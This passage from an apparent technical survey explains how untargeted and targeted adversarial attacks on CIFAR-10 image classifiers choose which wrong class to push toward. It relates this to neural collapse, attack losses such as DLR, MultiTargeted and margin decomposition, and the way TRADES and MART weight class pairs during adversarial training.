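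*Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which Hou and colleagues cite for other reasons, had already proved the exact identity as a lemma. The paper also noted that attacks on dog images favor cat over plane. To simplify the analysis, it then kept only the term for the class in which the attack ends. This approximation is reasonable when one class holds 87% or 95% of the share, but poor when it holds 51%.

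Pang and colleagues' lemma also covers attacks of the kind used in TRADES, which drive the prediction on the attacked image away from the prediction on the clean one. If f_j is the probability of class j on the clean image and f′_j its probability on the attacked image, the gradient becomes

∇L = Σ_j (f′_j − f_j) ∇z_j

where the sum now runs over all the classes and ∇z_j is taken at the attacked image. A class counts to the extent that its probability has changed. At the clean image nothing has changed yet and the gradient is zero, so this kind of attack has to begin with a small random perturbation. Hou and colleagues' own training method adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 for its first point. In the four-class example, suppose the attack has already raised cat by 1 and lowered dog by 1. Cat's probability has gone up by 36.9 percentage points and the probabilities of all wrong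 classes together by 37.9, so cat receives about 97% of the weight. The preference for cat is at least as strong as under cross-entropy.

### Angles and prototype norms

The identity explains why a wrong class with a high logit attracts the attack. It remains to connect a high logit with similarity. Hou and colleagues do this by writing the logit as a product of two lengths and a cosine:

z_j = ‖w_j‖ · ‖h‖ · cos θ_j

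Here θ_j is the angle between the image's representation and the prototype of class j. h has the same length for every class. If all the prototypes also had the same length, then of the wrong classes, the one at the smallest angle would have the highest logit and the largest share. By definition, that class and the true class form the hardest class pair for the image.

The argument holds exactly when the training loss forces every prototype to length 1. The share of class j is then proportional to exp(s · cos θ_j), where s is the length of the representation. Ordinary cross-entropy lets the prototypes have any length, so applying the argument there requires evidence that their lengths are similar.

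Hou and colleagues therefore measured the prototype lengths in three networks trained with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10. In ResNet-18, the lengths ranged from 1.082 for cat to 1.134 for automobile, with dog second shortest at 1.096. Cat also had the shortest prototype and automobile the longest in ResNet-34 (1.005 to 1.063) and ResNet-50 (1.032 to 1.106).

A 5% difference in prototype length is small but not negligible, because the exponential magnifies it. If cat has a logit of 6 on a dog image, a prototype as long as automobile's would raise that logit to about 6.3 and multiply cat's weight relative to the other wrong classes by 1.33. But the difference doesn't explain why so many dog images are classified as cats, because cat's shorter prototype lowers its positive logits. For the three related networks and one class-balanced dataset studied, the evidence supports the claim that angles affect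 the ranking more than lengths do.

Pang and colleagues offer a reason for the pattern. In their analysis of the training updates, a prototype tends to grow longer when its class has more images or easier ones. Every CIFAR-10 class has the same number of images, so on this account the pattern comes from automobile being easier to classify than cat.

Hypersphere embedding also provides a test of how the scale s affects an attack. The method sets both the representations and the prototypes to length 1, so the logits are cosines between −1 and 1. The training loss multiplies these cosines by s = 15 and subtracts a margin from the true class. A WideResNet-34-10 trained this way had a robust accuracy of 59.36% when PGD-20 attacked the model's own predictions, which use unscaled cosines. When the attack used the training loss instead, with its scale and margin, robust accuracy fell to 55.25%.

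The identity suggests that the scale was responsible, rather than the margin. The margin subtracts a constant from the true-class logit, which changes the gradient's size but not the share of weight each wrong class receives, and an attack that uses only the gradient's signs ignores its size. If two wrong classes differ by 0.3 in cosine, the closer one gets 1.35 times the weight of the other without scaling and 90 times the weight with it. The attack became stronger when the weight was spread less evenly across the wrong classes. The network without hypersphere embedding scored 53.97% under PGD-20, so most of the method's apparent 5.4-point advantage came from testing it at an unsuitable temperature.

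### The objection from neural collapse

Nearly equal prototype lengths also belong to a description of trained networks that seems to leave no room for hard pairs. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when developers continue to train a classifier after it labels practically all its training images correctly. They trained 480 networks, using three types of architecture and seven image datasets with equally many images per class. Four things tended to happen together, which they named neural collapse:

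- The representations of all training images of one class converge to a single point, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common center, become equally long and equally far apart.
- The prototypes line up with the class means.
- The network's decision becomes the same as choosing the nearest class mean.

With C classes, the cosine between any two centered class means approaches −1/(C − 1). For ten classes that is −1/9, or an angle of about 96 degrees. The cat mean is then as far from the dog mean as the truck mean is. Papyan and colleagues conclude that there is "no tendency towards higher confusion between any two classes than any other two". Recent work such as *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026) still describes training on balanced data this way.

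Under complete collapse, the gradient identity shows no preference among the wrong classes. A dog image sits at the dog mean, all nine wrong logits are equal, and each wrong class has a share of 11%. The ten prototypes of a collapsed network add up to zero, so the nine equal pushes combine into a single push directly away from the dog prototype and toward no other class in particular. If attacked images were like this, similarity between classes could not explain which class they end up in.

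Real prototypes do not always reach this arrangement. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) stresses that collapse is gradual, beginning before training accuracy is perfect and continuing long afterwards. Mopuri and colleagues report a cosine of 0.25 between mixing bowl and eggnog in ordinary ImageNet networks, far from the −0.001 of a fully collapsed network with 1,000 classes. Even if the prototypes were equidistant, the angles could still differ, because Hou and colleagues define the angle as the one between a prototype and the representation of a single image. An image of a dog, for example, could still lie closer to the cat prototype than to the truck prototype.

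Repeated attack steps can turn a representation's slight tilt toward one wrong class into a change of label. Suppose a ten-class network has fully collapsed prototypes of length 1 and representations of length 8.2, which gives a training loss of about 0.001. If a dog image's representation tilts about 6 degrees from the dog mean toward cat, cat receives 26% of the wrong-class probability, and each of the other wrong classes receives 9%. If an attack then repeatedly adds the share-weighted mixture of prototype differences to the representation, cat's share rises to 29%, 34%, 41%, 50% and 62% over the first five steps, and the sixth step changes the label to cat. An actual attack changes pixels and cannot move the representation so freely.

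### Similarity in the image's own representation

Whether images lean in this way depends on how much variation remains after training. Test images, which are used to measure robust accuracy, keep a good deal of it. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, repeated the measurements on both training and test images. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the representations of training images collapsed, while those of test images stayed spread out around their class means. Hui et al. found the same difference in other settings and concluded that collapse results from fitting the training set and is weak evidence about new images.

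The variation also has structure, even on training images. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five arbitrary pairs, such as cat with ship and airplane with dog, and trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish only the pairs. Its representations collapsed to five points by the usual measures, but the two original classes in each cluster still formed separate groups, even after 1,000 passes through the training data. The researchers used a clustering algorithm to recover ten labels from the representations without using the original labels, then trained a linear classifier on the recovered labels. It reached over 93% accuracy on the ten-class test set, about what the same architecture achieves with the full labels.

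That experiment shows that an apparently collapsed representation retains information about what is in the picture, but not that a dog's representation leans toward cat. The evidence for that lean is thinner. Hou and colleagues plotted the representations of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in two dimensions and found dogs and cats next to each other, but such plots distort distances. The probabilities on clean images are better evidence because, without a bias term, a higher logit for cat than for truck means a larger projection onto cat's prototype.

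In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a VGG and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 400 passes through the data, long enough for neural collapse, and then ran ten steps of untargeted PGD at 8/255 on the training images. Random noise of comparable size barely disturbed the collapsed representations. Under the attack, the networks misclassified every image, and the representations moved from the true class mean to near another class mean, typically one at a small angle to the true one. The researchers call this cluster leaping.

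The identity explains why an attacked representation moves to one wrong class. As soon as one wrong class is slightly ahead of the others, it gets more weight at each step, until the push toward it dominates. This result is not obvious, because the loss rewards an attack for leaving the true class, and the representation might have ended up somewhere between the other classes.

After the attack, some classes also received many more images than others, and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, some might receive none. So attacks move images disproportionately into certain classes, even with training images and equidistant class means. But Su and colleagues count images only by predicted label, so their figures can't distinguish hard pairs from classes like cat that attract errors from across the dataset.

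In a second experiment, Su and colleagues ran a targeted attack that tried to make the model classify each image as the next class in the dataset's numbering. For CIFAR-10, this includes unlikely changes such as dog to frog and truck to airplane. The attack succeeded on every image, so it could reach unusual classes within the limit, at least for these ten pairs. The untargeted attack's uneven results therefore probably reflect the direction of its gradient rather than an inability to reach the neglected classes.

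Collapse gives little protection at this perturbation limit, where accuracy under a standard attack is 0%, although Papyan and colleagues had argued that it makes networks more robust. *CCAR* (2026) argues that equidistance is the wrong goal. Its proposed training method assigns different classes to separate blocks of dimensions, so that an attack has to cross dimensions that the class leaves nearly unused. The claim that this block structure produces the robustness comes from the paper itself.

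The preference for some classes may also arise before the last layer. The gradient of each logit passes through ∇h, which describes how far a small change in the pixels can move the representation in each direction. If it is easier to add cat features to dog pictures than truck features, the push toward cat is larger even when all the shares are equal. Neural collapse describes only where the representations end up, so it leaves open whether this happens. Su and colleagues found that the damage builds up late in the network. In the early layers of an ordinary network, choosing the nearest class mean still gave the right label for about 40% of attacked images, although the final output was wrong for all of them.

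In adversarial training, whether the representations collapse depends on the loss. When Su and colleagues trained on PGD-attacked images until the networks classified them perfectly, the clean and attacked representations collapsed to the same equidistant arrangement, with more spread among the attacked ones. They found no collapse with TRADES. The measures of collapse were about ten times worse, and the class means did not approach equal distances even long after the training loss had become negligible. On test images, the adversarially trained networks were even further from collapse than ordinary ones. The objection is therefore weakest for the images and models on which researchers measure robust accuracy.

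## When the gradient misses the easiest class to reach

An untargeted attack first moves toward the wrong class with the highest logit, because that class has the most weight in the gradient. But the easiest class to reach is the one with the nearest decision boundary, and that distance depends on both the gap between its logit and the true class's logit and how quickly changes to the pixels close that gap. A class with a low logit can therefore be the easier target if the pixels affect it strongly enough.

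### The distance to a class boundary

The usual estimate of this distance comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*. It divides the gap between the logits of the true class and class j by the norm of that gap's gradient. If the perturbation limit applies to each pixel value separately, as it usually does on CIFAR-10, the right norm is the sum of the absolute values in the gradient (the dual of the norm that defines the limit):

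d_j = (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇(z_j − z_y)‖₁

If every pixel value moves by d in the direction that narrows the gap, the gap shrinks by d times that sum, so the distance to the boundary is the gap divided by the sum. This is exact for a linear classifier. The distances of 1 unit to cat and 2 units to truck in the three-class model follow the same rule, with the Euclidean norm in place of the sum.

Real networks are not linear, so DeepFool repeats the estimate. It computes the distance to every wrong class, moves the image to the nearest estimated boundary, and starts again from there until the label changes. It then lengthens the whole perturbation by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary. The method is greedy, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues don't claim it finds the smallest possible change.

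Suppose a dog photograph has only two serious rivals, with these invented values:

| Wrong class | Logit gap | Norm of the gap's gradient | Distance | False-class share | Part of the weighted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 50 | 10.2/255 | 98% | 92% |
| Truck | 6 | 240 | 6.4/255 | 2% | 8% |

An attack limited to 8/255 can reach truck but not cat. It can reduce truck's gap of 6 by up to 7.5, but cat's gap of 2 by at most 1.6. Yet about 92% of the gradient (each class's weight times the length of its push) goes to cat. For a given length of push, the distance to a class grows in proportion to its gap, whereas its weight falls exponentially with the gap.

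Whether the attack fails depends on how often the cat and truck gradients conflict. If both are spread evenly over the image, the cat gradient sets the sign of PGD's step wherever the two disagree. If they disagree at half of the pixel values, the progress toward truck cancels out, and the attack ends 0.4 short of cat and no closer to truck than it began. The attack would cross truck's boundary only if the gradients agreed at about 90% of the pixel values. A targeted attack toward truck would succeed easily.

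Such cases are probably uncommon. In Mopuri and colleagues' tests, DeepFool nearly always swapped the top two labels, so the runner-up, the class with the second-highest logit, usually also had the nearest boundary. But robust accuracy depends on the images that are hardest to attack, and a few percent of them can change a ranking.

### What different losses follow

PGD could avoid the problem by computing every distance, as DeepFool does, but that needs a gradient for every class, while the cross-entropy gradient takes one backward pass however many classes there are. Because of these extra gradients, untargeted FAB becomes impractical on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so Croce and Hein use a targeted version in AutoAttack.

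Most attacks instead change the loss. A common choice is Carlini and Wagner's, known as the margin loss:

max_(j≠y) z_j − z_y

It is positive exactly when the model is wrong. Its gradient pushes only toward the current runner-up, rather than toward several classes at once. In the example, however, this makes things worse, because truck's share of the push falls from 8% to zero. The attack would push toward truck only if truck's logit happened to overtake cat's along the way.

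The untargeted DLR loss divides the margin by the gap between the first and third logits. If truck ranks third, differentiating the loss gives truck a negative weight, one third the size of cat's. Truck's gradient is so much longer than cat's that this negative part outweighs the push toward cat (80 against 50), so the first steps would lead mainly away from truck, the only reachable class. Croce and Hein intended something close to this, since they wanted the loss to favor points where the true class and the runner-up have nearly equal logits and the third class is well below them, which is sensible when the runner-up is the right target.

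### Trying one class at a time

The direct remedy is to target different wrong classes in separate runs instead of relying on the ranking. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) proposed such an attack, MultiTargeted, in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. It runs PGD several times, each time using the loss z_t − z_y with a different wrong class t. An image counts as misclassified if any run ends in a wrong label. The targeted parts of AutoAttack use the same approach.

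Gowal and colleagues illustrate the advantage of targeting each class separately with an input that can move only left or right. Moving right raises the score of class 1, but never enough to beat the true class. Moving left raises the score of class 2, which beats the true class near the edge of the allowed range. An attack on the margin loss follows whichever of the two classes is ahead at its random starting point. If it starts on the right, it moves to the right-hand edge and fails. With two random starts, the attack succeeds 75% of the time, while running it once for each class always succeeds.

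They then drew a million random three-class linear classifiers and ran ordinary PGD with two starts on each. When a misclassification existed, PGD found one 96.16% of the time overall, but only 92.39% of the time when just one wrong class was reachable. It did even worse when there were more classes and few of them were reachable, the situation one would expect with a good classifier.

If the network is linear within the perturbation limit, running MultiTargeted once for each wrong class is also proven to find the best attack. Each difference z_t − z_y is then linear, so gradient ascent can't get stuck on it, whereas the margin loss is the maximum of several such differences and can have a separate peak for each. The result is relevant to adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks because they are nearly linear around their images, but the guarantee holds only when the network is exactly linear.

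MultiTargeted gained less in practice than the toy example might suggest. With the same number of gradient computations as the ordinary attack, it lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model from 44.51% to 44.05%, and that of a TRADES model from 53.70% to 53.07%. The ordinary attacks were already very thorough, with 180 restarts of 1,000 steps. On handwritten digits, where the model was far from linear, ordinary PGD did slightly better, lowering robust accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted.

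Croce and Hein found larger differences with a smaller budget. Switching from untargeted to targeted APGD on the DLR loss lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model by 1.75 points and that of TRADES by 0.94. Across their 24 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, the median drop was about 2.7 points and the largest was 12.48. The targeted attack had nine runs and the untargeted attack had five, so the extra computation may explain part of the difference.

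*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) compared untargeted PGD on the cross-entropy loss with two multi-target attacks on 17 published models. The table gives the robust accuracy of six of these models on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Untargeted PGD | MultiTargeted | Targeted APGD-DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 44.67% | 44.52% |
| Hypersphere embedding | 52.87% | 51.17% | 51.10% |
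| TRADES | 54.98% | 52.61% | 52.53% |
| MART | 55.84% | 51.00% | 50.95% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 43.37% | 37.29% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 66.30% | 37.53% |

The first four rows change by less than five points, but that is enough to drop MART from first to third among them. In the last two rows, a defence that seemed excellent is worse than standard adversarial training.

These drops may overstate the number of images where the attack can reach truck but not the higher-scoring cat. Unlike cross-entropy, a targeted attack commits to a single class, and that alone could help even if the class is the runner-up. A result from Gowal and colleagues suggests this, since MultiTargeted clearly beat ordinary PGD on three of their four CIFAR-10 models even when it tried only the two highest-scoring wrong classes.

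### Changing the temperature

Tian and colleagues tested the effect of commitment more directly. Their Temperature-PGD is PGD on the cross-entropy with the logits multiplied by a constant 1/T before the softmax. A constant above 1 shifts weight to the runner-up class, but the attack still has no chosen target.

They tried constants of 2, 5, 10 and 50 on four large CIFAR-10 networks and kept the strongest attack for each.

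| Training method | PGD-20 | Temperature-PGD | Constant 1/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.1% | 51.8% | 2 |
| TRADES | 56.3% | 54.6% | 5 |
| MART | 58.2% | 54.3% | 5 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 60.7% | 50.4% | 50 |

Sharpening made the attack stronger on every model. The effect was largest with hypersphere embedding, whose unscaled cosine logits spread the weight over all the wrong classes. Robust accuracy dropped mostly in classes where it was already low. With hypersphere embedding, it fell from 34.5% to 17.6% for cats and from 47.9% to 23.0% for deer, but only from 70.5% to 66.9% for horses.

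Sharpening helped the attack in these results, but it would hurt in the truck example. Multiplying the logits by 2 would raise cat's part of the gradient from 92% to 99.8%, while dividing them by 4 would give truck 64% and probably let the attack succeed. On real robust models, the more common problem with cross-entropy seems to be that its gradient is spread over too many classes. For TRADES and MART, sharpening removed 1.7 and 3.9 points, not far below the 2.4 and 4.8 points that MultiTargeted removed in Ma and colleagues' tests. The comparison is rough because the networks and the number of steps differed, but it suggests that much of the benefit of multiple targets comes from concentrating on one class at a time.

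Tian and colleagues didn't try any constant below 1, however, so their experiment could not find images on which a wider spread would help.

Using a softmax temperature during training can also cause an attack to fail if the attack doesn't adjust for it. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained a ResNet-50 on clean CIFAR-10 images with its logits divided by 100, then attacked it without the division. Accuracy was 94.29% under PGD-20 but 37.32% under a Carlini-Wagner attack. They interpret the first number as real robustness to untargeted attacks. A likelier explanation is the rounding problem that Croce and Hein described, because a network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to produce very large logits.

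Even the 37.32% is doubtful. The same Carlini–Wagner attack left an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 with 19.19%, although PGD-20 brought that network to zero.

### Imbalanced gradients

Targeting the easiest class to reach isn't always enough. In the table of multi-target attacks, MultiTargeted tried all nine wrong classes on the adversarial interpolation model and left its accuracy at 66.30%, although its true robust accuracy is below 38%. The problem here is the direction the attack takes within a pair of classes.

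The margin loss has two parts, so an attack can raise the wrong logit or lower the true one. Ma and colleagues use the term imbalanced gradients for cases where one part dominates and points the attack in the wrong direction. In their example, a single input value can move by up to 2 in either direction. Moving right lowers the true logit steeply at first, so the gradient points right, but the input is still classified correctly at the edge of the range. Moving left raises the wrong logit, less steeply at first, but eventually changes the predicted label.

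The measure of this effect uses only the pixel values where the two parts of the gradient have opposite signs. The net gradient is summed separately over the values where the first part is larger in magnitude and those where the second is, and the larger total is divided by the smaller. Several defences with high apparent robustness had much higher ratios than standard adversarial training. On four of them, an attack that only raised the highest wrong logit beat an attack on the full margin, although it used less information about the loss. On those four, attacking the cross-entropy worked about as well as only lowering the true logit.

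The Margin Decomposition attack uses its first 20 steps on one part of the margin and the other 80 on the full margin. It switches parts between restarts. Without trying classes in turn, it reduced the adversarial interpolation model's accuracy to 45.07%, compared with 66.30% under MultiTargeted, and the feature scattering model's to 42.16%. For six of the 17 models, it lowered accuracy by over two percentage points more than the best earlier untargeted attack did.

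One cause is label smoothing, which both of these methods use. It trains the model to divide some probability evenly among the wrong classes instead of giving it all to the true one. When Ma and colleagues added heavy smoothing to standard adversarial training, robust accuracy rose from 45.32% to 51.15% under PGD but went from 44.70% to 44.54% under the Margin Decomposition attack, so the model had not become more robust. PGD probably overestimated robustness because the wrong classes had nearly equal probabilities, which left a gradient that mostly lowers the true logit, as under complete neural collapse.

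A defence can therefore make confusions look less concentrated without removing any. AutoAttack finds most of these cases. Replacing two of its four attacks with versions of Margin Decomposition lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.40 points on any model tested.

### Recent attack losses

No single loss is best on every model, so an attack can use several in the same run. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that switching between cross-entropy and DLR during PGD lowered robust accuracy by 1.39 points on average compared with using one loss throughout.

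At a conference in April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, presented a similar idea for APGD. Their simplest version initializes the attack with cross-entropy and then optimizes DLR. An improved version adds a few early steps based on the class ranked tenth. On a WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10, the results were:

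| Attack | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted APGD, cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 s |
| Untargeted APGD, DLR | 68.23% | 276 s |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 s |
| The same with the extra early steps | 67.44% | 275 s |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 67.29% | 1,938 s |

The improved untargeted attack came within 0.2 points of the targeted one in 11 of 12 comparisons, which included CIFAR-100 and a reduced ImageNet. The exception was a model for house numbers, where the gap was 0.7 points. These results are the best evidence that cases like the truck example are rare on current robust models. If many images could be pushed only into an unlikely class, an attack that never aims at such classes could hardly have come so close.

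Another approach sets the temperature for each image automatically. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a loss called MIFPE that divides the logits by the gap between the top two and then applies cross-entropy. The division makes this gap 1, whatever the scale of the model's logits. They report that 100 untargeted steps with this loss give results comparable to AutoAttack's 4,900.

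Yu and colleagues study a kind of defence that exploits the pull toward the easiest wrong class. The model has two outputs for each class, a real one and a dummy, and learns to put attacked dogs into "dummy dog". At test time it counts dummy dog as dog. An ordinary attack lowers the real dog logit, so the image moves into the dummy class and the final answer is still correct. One such model on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 58.61% under AutoAttack, the standard test, but only 29.52% under Yu and colleagues' attack, which lowers both dog logits at once. AutoAttack overstated the model's robustness by a factor of about two because the easiest class to reach was harmless by design.

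### What a confusion matrix leaves out

An untargeted attack puts each image in one cell of the confusion matrix, even if it could have pushed the image into several. The concentration in a few cells therefore shows which classes the attack's loss leads to. On well-trained models without tricks like the dummy class, the attack's result also shows fairly reliably whether an image can be misclassified at all, but not how many other classes it could have been pushed into.

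Suppose two models each label 40% of attacked dogs as cats, but the attack could also have turned any of those dogs into a deer or a frog in the first model, and only into a cat in the second. The two confusion matrices could be identical. Yet preventing attacks from turning dogs into cats would do nothing for the first model's robust accuracy, while it would raise the second's by up to 40 points on dogs. Real models are probably a mixture, since when Tian and colleagues removed dogs from the training data, many, but not all, of the cats that had been mistaken for dogs were classified correctly.

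A fuller picture requires running a targeted attack toward every wrong class for every image and recording which attacks succeed. AutoAttack already makes most of those attempts on CIFAR-10, but its score records only whether any of them succeeded. Even the full record would give only a lower bound on how many classes are reachable, because a targeted attack can fail for the reasons Ma and colleagues found even when the class boundary is well within the perturbation limit.

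## Which class pairs each training loss learns from

An attack changes the pixels to raise the loss, and training changes the model's weights to lower it. Both use gradients of the same loss, so splitting the gradient by class shows how much each class pair contributes to a training update, just as it does for an attack's direction. With cross-entropy, easy pairs contribute little even before any reweighting.

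### The gradient with respect to the weights

Nothing in the derivation of the gradient identity depends on taking the gradient with respect to pixels. For the model's weights θ it becomes

∇_θ L = Σ_(j≠y) p_j ∇_θ (z_j − z_y)

where the p_j are the probabilities on the attacked image. Training takes a step against this gradient, so it lowers each wrong logit relative to the true one, with p_j as the weight.

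The last layer shows this most simply. Since z_j = w_j · h, one update with learning rate η changes the prototypes as follows:

w_j ← w_j − η p_j h

w_y ← w_y + η (1 − p_y) h

A model assigned the dog photograph probabilities of 86.5% dog, 11.7% cat, 1.6% horse and 0.2% truck. If an attack changes these to 45%, 45%, 8% and 2%, training on the attacked image moves the cat prototype away from the image's representation 22.5 times as far as the truck prototype. Cat has 82% of the wrong-class weight, horse about 15% and truck about 4%. The attack also makes the update larger, because it raises the total probability of the wrong classes from 13.5% to 55%. In the earlier layers, the update depends on the length of each class's push as well as its weight, as the attack does.

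The total weight of the pair (y, j) in one pass through the training data is the sum of p_j over all attacked images of class y. These totals form a confusion matrix with probabilities in place of counts. If the model mostly classifies attacked dogs as cats, the dog–cat pair already dominates what it learns from dogs. The probabilities are usually less uneven than the counts. For example, the attacked photograph above adds 0.08 to the dog–horse cell, but would add nothing to that cell in a matrix of counts because its predicted label isn't horse.

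Hou and colleagues justify their reweighting partly by arguing that easy pairs contribute less to training than hard ones. The identity shows that this is true for cross-entropy. But easy pairs already contribute less before any reweighting, so this isn't in itself a reason to reduce their contribution further.

### What explicit weights can add

Suppose a developer multiplies the term for each wrong class by a factor. Doubling cat's factor raises its share from 82% to 90%, and setting the factors for horse and truck to zero raises it to 100%. If the total size of the update stays the same, cat's push can grow by at most 22%, while the push from the easy pairs can fall to zero. On an image like this one, reweighting mostly removes the easy pairs. If the total size grows instead, part of the effect is the same as giving the whole image more weight.

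Explicit weights have more room to increase the leading pair's share when a dataset has many classes. Suppose a model assigns an attacked ImageNet picture 45% for the true class and 25% for the most similar wrong class, and spreads the remaining 30% evenly over the other 998. Each of those 998 classes gets only 0.03%, but together they hold 55% of the wrong-class weight. The leading pair has the other 45%, which explicit weights could more than double.

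Explicit weights could also keep training the model to separate a pair of classes after cross-entropy has almost stopped doing so. Once the true class has 99% of the probability, cross-entropy gives all the wrong classes a combined weight of 0.01, even if an attack not tried in training could still make the model classify a dog as a cat.

They cannot correct a misleading ranking, though. If cat has a higher probability but truck has the nearer decision boundary, extra weight on cat shifts the update further from truck, the class the attack would reach.

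### Four losses on one attacked image

Some widely used losses already weight the pairs differently, although their designers had other aims. The table gives the derivative of each loss with respect to the logits of the attacked dog photograph. A positive derivative means the update lowers that logit.

| Loss | Dog | Cat | Horse | Truck | Cat's share of the wrong-class weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
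| Cross-entropy | −0.550 | 0.450 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Boosted cross-entropy (MART) | −0.918 | 0.900 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 98% |
| Margin loss | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| TRADES divergence | −0.415 | 0.333 | 0.064 | 0.018 | 80% |

The boosted cross-entropy is part of MART, the relative of TRADES that Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, proposed. If m is the wrong class with the highest probability, the loss is

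BCE = −log p_y − log(1 − p_m)

The second term penalizes the leading wrong class directly. Raising z_m increases p_m at the rate p_m(1 − p_m), and raising any other logit z_j lowers p_m at the rate p_m p_j. Dividing both by 1 − p_m, as the logarithm requires, gives the derivatives of the second term: p_m for class m and −p_m p_j / (1 − p_m) for the others. Adding the cross-entropy weights then gives

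- 2p_m for the leading wrong class
- p_j (1 − 2p_m) / (1 − p_m) for every other wrong class

Cat's weight doubles from 0.45 to 0.90, while horse and truck lose more than four fifths of theirs. When p_m is above one half, the weights of the other wrong classes become negative. If the attack had left dog at 30%, cat at 60%, horse at 8% and truck at 2%, the weights would be 1.2 for cat, −0.04 for horse and −0.01 for truck. The update would then raise the logits of horse and truck, because this takes probability away from cat. The second term changes the weights much less on images that the attack has barely affected. With cat at 10%, the other wrong classes keep 89% of their weight.

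Wang and colleagues argue that attacked images need a stronger classifier than clean ones do, and they add the second term to widen the decision margin. They don't describe this loss in terms of class pairs. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) uses the same loss on attacked images for similar reasons.

MART's full loss also includes a divergence like the one in TRADES:

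BCE( f(x′), y ) + λ · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) ) · (1 − f_y(x))

Here x′ is the attacked image and f_y(x) is the probability of the true class on the clean image. The last factor therefore gives more weight to images the model misclassifies without an attack. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* gives the original setting as λ = 6. For the dog photograph, this multiplies the divergence by 0.81, and the full loss gives cat 93% of the wrong-class weight on the attacked image.

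The margin loss z_m − z_y puts its entire gradient on the leading pair. The gradient stays the same size however confident the model is, unless the developer adds a cut-off. Replacing the highest wrong logit with log Σ_(j≠y) exp(z_j) gives a soft margin, whose derivative for each wrong class is that class's false-class share. The soft margin therefore gives cat a share of 82%, as cross-entropy does. The cross-entropy gradient is the soft-margin gradient multiplied by 1 − p_y, so on a single image the two losses' updates differ only in size.

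*MMA Training* (2018) uses this relation to connect adversarial training with the distance to the decision boundary. If the perturbation limit is no larger than a soft version of that distance, adversarial training with cross-entropy approximately maximizes a lower bound on the distance. With a larger limit, it maximizes an upper bound, so the distance may not grow. Training harder to separate dogs from cats therefore doesn't guarantee that the boundary moves farther from dog images that the attack can already get classified as cats.

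*MMA Training* adapts the perturbation limit to each image. Its CIFAR-10 model had a reported robust accuracy of 47.18%, but Croce and Hein measured 41.44% under AutoAttack, below the 44.04% of Mądry and colleagues' model. This comparison tests enlarging margins image by image, not the pure margin loss in the table.

### The TRADES divergence

Like the attack that TRADES uses during training, the divergence weights a class by how much its probability has changed. The derivation starts by splitting the divergence between the clean prediction f and the attacked prediction f′ into two sums:

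KL = Σ_k f_k log f_k − Σ_k f_k log f′_k

Only the second sum depends on the attacked logits. The derivative of log f′_k with respect to the attacked logit of class j is 1 − f′_j when k = j and −f′_j otherwise. Multiplying by −f_k and summing over k gives f′_j − f_j, because the clean probabilities sum to one.

Cat's probability rises by 0.333, from 0.117 to 0.45. That is 80% of the total rise over the wrong classes, which is 0.415. Truck's share is 4.3%, slightly higher than the 3.6% under cross-entropy, because the attack added nearly all of truck's probability.

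The divergence also depends on the clean prediction, so it changes the logits of the clean image as well. The derivative there is

f_j ( log(f_j / f′_j) − KL )

which is 0.239 for dog and −0.202 for cat. On the clean photograph the update lowers dog's logit and raises cat's, making the two predictions agree partly by making the clean one less certain. The clean cross-entropy term pushes the other way, but its weight on dog is only 0.135, while the usual setting of β = 6 brings the divergence's to 1.43. TRADES therefore pushes dog and cat apart on the attacked photograph and together on the clean one.

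MART concentrates on the leading pair more than TRADES does. In Ma and colleagues' tests, it beat TRADES under untargeted PGD but did worse under targeted APGD. A possible reason, based on the derivatives, is that MART's boosted loss pushes the leading wrong class down and leaves the others alone or raises them. This evens out the wrong-class probabilities, so a cross-entropy attack spreads its push over more classes. Tian and colleagues found that sharpening the logits lowered MART's score more than TRADES's, which fits this explanation. The explanation remains a guess, because the two methods also differ in other ways.

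### Attacking toward the most confusing class

The weights depend on the probabilities after the attack, so a developer can also change them by choosing the attack's target. Suppose that after an attack toward truck, the model assigned the dog photograph probabilities of 70% dog, 10% cat, 5% horse and 15% truck. Cross-entropy would then give truck half of the wrong-class weight and cat only a third.

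Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, made one-step training work by aiming the attack at the most confusing class, which is the wrong class with the highest probability on the clean image. Earlier work had aimed at the least likely class.

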